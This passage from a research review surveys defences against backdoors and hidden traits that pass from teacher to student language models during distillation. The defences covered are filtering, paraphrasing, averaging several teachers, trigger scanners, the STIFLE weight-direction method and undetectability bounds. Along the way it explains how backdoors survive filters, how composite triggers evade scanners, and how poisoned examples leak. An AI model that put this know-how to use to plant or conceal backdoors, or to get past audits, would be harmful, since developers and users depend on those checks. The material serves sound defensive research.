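| Filter the teacher's answers | Fewer training examples | Yes, in small experiments |
| Paraphrase the teacher's answers | Not measured | No |
| Combine several teachers | Not measured | Not with language models |
| Search a model for triggers | None, since the model stays the same | On backdoored models, not their students |
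| Remove a suspect direction from the student's weights | Little, in tests on preferences | No |

Training the student on text rather than probabilities is the best-supported precaution when the data do not contain the trigger. The student may learn just as much this way, since Mansurov's student models learned scientific knowledge at least as well from text as from probabilities. The protection weakens with very large datasets and largely disappears once triggered prompts get into the data.

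A teacher from another family should block signals that depend on shared weights, though not those that any model can learn. It can also make the student less capable. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes an experiment on this loss of capability in which the student, rather than the teacher, was compromised. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and "off-model" means that another model wrote the answers.) The researchers planted fifteen different backdoors in copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the copies on a Llama model's answers to Alpaca questions, without using a trigger.

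The researchers measured how much of the backdoor each copy lost and how much of its score on 500 mathematics problems it kept. Losing half of both would not be an improvement, because a developer could get the same result by sending half of all prompts to the original model and half to a useless one. Training on the Llama answers often damaged the models' abilities substantially. The best remedy was to train briefly afterwards on answers from the backdoored model, which often restored the lost ability without bringing back much of the backdoor. This worked best after only 10 steps, or 320 examples.

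The researchers point out two weaknesses. They chose the best checkpoints by the backdoor's success rate, which a real developer could not measure. The backdoored model's own answers could also carry the backdoor back into it, especially if an attacker had prepared for this. To limit this risk, they suggest training many times on a few examples. Feng's team found some support for this, since training repeatedly on a small set of number sequences passed on a cat preference less well than training on many different ones.

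### Filtering and rewriting the data

A developer can read the teacher's answers and delete suspicious ones. This works when the planted behaviour is visible, as with replies entirely in French to English questions. It works much less well against faint signals, though the most thorough tests, by Draganov and colleagues, used poisoned data from teachers prompted to have a preference rather than teachers with a backdoor.

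Researchers tested eleven defences on the data, some of them stronger than any real developer could use. One gave a language model a full description of the attack, including its target, and asked it to delete suspicious answers. Another compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset. A third had a different model paraphrase every answer. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled poisoned examples to sort answers into clean data and four kinds of poison. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. None of the defences consistently stopped the attack, though the main ones stopped two older attacks that hide information in a model's outputs.

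The conditional version of the attack also survived the strongest filters. Still, paraphrasing and a stricter judge each weakened the Catholic preference.

Deletion has the same limit for ordinary traits. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes experiments in which students picked up some of a teacher's traits, such as displaying negative emotion. Removing every prompt and answer that mentioned a trait did not generally stop students from picking it up.

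Strict filters have also failed on backdoored teachers. Dubiński's students were trained only on valid number sequences and still learned the French backdoor. The researchers had selected the sequences that carried the most signal, however, so an ordinary developer's filtered data would probably pass on less. In the "mango" experiment, a weak liking for owls got through the filter, but the trigger apparently did not.

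The choice of prompts may matter as much as the filter. Draganov's team sorted Alpaca prompts by how many good answers each allows. Poison in 5,000 answers to very open prompts, such as requests for a story, made a student name Catholicism as its favourite religion in more than half of its replies. With 5,000 moderately open prompts, it did so in less than 20%. Questions with one short answer leave the teacher little room to pass anything on, but a student trained only on those would learn less about writing and conversation.

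Prompts that the attacker cannot predict should also help against composite triggers. De Muri and colleagues found that an attacker who had prepared only for Alpaca had a 7.8% success rate in a student distilled on ShareGPT conversations, compared with 37.7% when the attacker had prepared for both datasets. Private prompts would still contain common English words, so they lower the risk without removing it. The first version of the paper left defences to future work, but the conference version studies potential defences.

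### Combining several teachers

Developers who suspect that one source is compromised, but don't know which, can compare several. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes consensus decoding, a method by Narang and colleagues (2026) for cases where a developer has several datasets for the same task and a minority of them carry a hidden trait. The method keeps the trait out of the system's final answers, but a student trained on a contaminated dataset still acquires it, so anyone who later runs that student alone is not protected.

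A developer could also combine teachers before distilling, and the way of combining them matters. With the invented numbers from the earlier refusal example, one compromised teacher opens with a refusal with probability 0.005 when a prompt contains one of its three trigger words. Two clean teachers each do so with probability 0.0001. If the student copies the compromised teacher alone, it refuses about 93% of prompts that contain all three words.

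If the developer averages the three teachers' probabilities, the student's target probability is about 0.0017. Each word then adds about 2.85 to the log-odds of a refusal instead of 3.9, and the whole trigger still produces a refusal about 34% of the time. If the developer averages the log-probabilities, each word adds only about 1.3, and the whole trigger produces a refusal about 0.5% of the time. Averaging log-probabilities favours answers to which all the teachers give a high probability, so it suppresses a behaviour that only one of them has, which could include a useful skill.

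This calculation assumes the effects of the words add up and the other teachers are clean. Two teachers built from the same compromised base model could both have the backdoor, and averaging would then preserve it. The teachers would also have to share a vocabulary, and running three large models takes about three times as much compute as running one.

### Auditing the finished student

A developer should test the student even if the teacher has passed a scan, because a backdoor can be inactive in the teacher and active only in its students. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in image classifiers.

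Draganov's team audited their poisoned students in several ways. An automated auditor questioned each student over many turns, and the researchers also asked it directly about its favourite things. For open-weight students, they wrote the start of an answer, such as a statement of loyalty, and let the model finish it. These audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they did worse when the preference depended on a trigger. This is expected, because a question about a favourite religion will expose a constant preference but may not activate a conditional one.

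Even so, a backdoor's effect can appear without the trigger. De Muri's Llama student answered 1.9% of ordinary users' prompts in French without the trigger, compared with about 0% for students of a clean teacher. An auditor who sent it 1,000 ordinary English prompts would expect about 19 French replies. The matching student with the harmful-request backdoor would show no such sign, because without the trigger it complied less often than students of a clean teacher. Dubiński's students gave no French replies to ordinary questions.

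### Searching for the trigger

Some researchers instead try to recover the trigger from the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models to test how well this works. They argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because models contain many harmless conditions that resemble backdoors. For instance, a request to respond in Spanish makes a model switch language, as a backdoor trigger might. Their defender therefore knows the planted behaviour and can read the weights, but cannot see the training data.

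They first attached thousands of candidate tokens to harmful requests, one at a time. In several models the planted trigger was among the tokens that worked best, but many other tokens worked too, because planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. A standard method that optimises a string of text until the model complies also found general jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger. Another method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind the post, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

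Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They learned steering vectors that made the model show the known behaviour without the trigger, then compared these vectors with concepts the model represents internally. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports a scanner that works without being told the trigger or the planted behaviour. This seems to contradict Hughes's team, but the scanner uses a different clue, which is that models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The researchers give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

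The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this output and tests each for three signs of a trigger. Triggers tend to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the model's next words more predictable, and change its output sharply. The strings need not match the trigger exactly. For example, in a very small Gemma model, single tokens from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The researchers recovered working triggers in several kinds of backdoored model. Scanning does not change a model's abilities.

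The scanner is better suited to the teacher than to a distilled student, though, because a student that inherited its backdoor from clean data never trained on poisoned examples and so can't leak them. Composite triggers may also be harder for the scanner to find, because it tests unbroken strings and the words of a composite trigger can be scattered through the prompt.

### Comparing the student with its base model

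Unlike most auditors, developers who distil know exactly which model the student started from, so they can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method that looks for new behaviours in a fine-tuned model without its training data. Both ideas could be applied to a student, but distillation on 52,000 varied prompts changes a model in many ways, and a faint backdoor may be a small part of the difference.

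Egan and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing several students. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write several datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. They assume that the teacher's hidden trait changes every copy in nearly the same way, while useful skills change the copies by different amounts. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the matrix that records how the changes vary across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

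$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

When the trait and a skill vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. In an invented example, four datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the trait's direction and by 6, 1, 9 and 4 in a skill's direction. The skill's average change is five times as large, but the trait's average divided by its variance is 1/0.005 = 200, while the skill's is 5/8.5, or about 0.6. The estimate therefore lies almost entirely in the trait's direction.

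They tested this on Qwen2.5 students with rank-8 LoRA, using teachers prompted to love particular animals and ten kinds of task, including number lists, news summaries and reasoning about everyday questions. To treat a student trained on one task, they calculated the direction from the other nine and subtracted some of it from the student's weights:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha \langle \Delta, \hat u\rangle\, \hat u$$

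In every case shown, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference for the animal with almost no loss of performance on the task. At much higher values, between about 5 and 8, the students mentioned the animal even when asked questions such as what the capital of France is, so someone who did not know the trait could discover it.

Earlier remedies depend on knowing the trait in advance, so a developer cannot apply them to an unknown backdoor. One puts the system prompt that produced the trait into the student's training examples, so that the student does not learn to show the trait without that prompt. Others leave the divergence tokens out of the loss or remove the steering vector that carries the preference.

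STIFLE has not been tried on a backdoor, and Egan's team leaves conditional traits for later work. STIFLE may not find a backdoor, because a composite trigger's signal may be far less consistent across datasets than the method assumes. De Muri's French backdoor reached 62.8% in a student distilled on Alpaca but 10.6% in one distilled on mathematics. Egan's team argues that a trait that transfers so unevenly is not much of a threat. That seems wrong for backdoors, because a developer who happens to use a dataset that transfers the backdoor well would still get a student with a working backdoor.

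### Training a student to expose its teacher

Distillation can also serve as a test of the teacher. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers whether developers could use distillation to remove, or possibly detect, a powerful model's hidden misalignment, and notes that distilling a model is much cheaper than training it. In a June 2026 post, Redwood Research added that a student that inherits the misalignment may be easier to catch than its teacher, while one that does not may be a capable and harmless replacement.

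An auditor could plausibly find a backdoor in a student after missing it in the teacher, because students sometimes lose the condition that kept the behaviour hidden. Without the trigger, for instance, De Muri's Qwen student complied with harmful requests far more often than its teacher did, so an auditor would probably have noticed the problem only in the student.

Some distillation data can make a student more likely to comply with harmful requests even when the teacher is clean. Students of a clean Llama 3 teacher complied with about 20% of harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, compared with about 10% after training on the other datasets. An auditor would therefore need to compare a suspect teacher's student with students of clean teachers before blaming the teacher. Detecting a compromised student also doesn't identify the trigger.

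Some backdoors may be beyond any such test. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how someone who trains a model can plant backdoors in a large class of feedforward networks so that the backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance. This distance, $\delta$, limits what any test can achieve, even with full access to the weights. For every test $A$ that does not use the attacker's secret,

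$$\bigl|\Pr[A \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[A \text{ flags an honest model}]\bigr| \le \delta$$

If $\delta$ were 0.01, an audit that wrongly flagged 5% of honest models could flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. Redwood's proposal to distill a student and examine it is also a test of the teacher's weights, so the same limit applies. The result does not establish that such a backdoor would pass to a student, or that anyone could plant one in a large language model.
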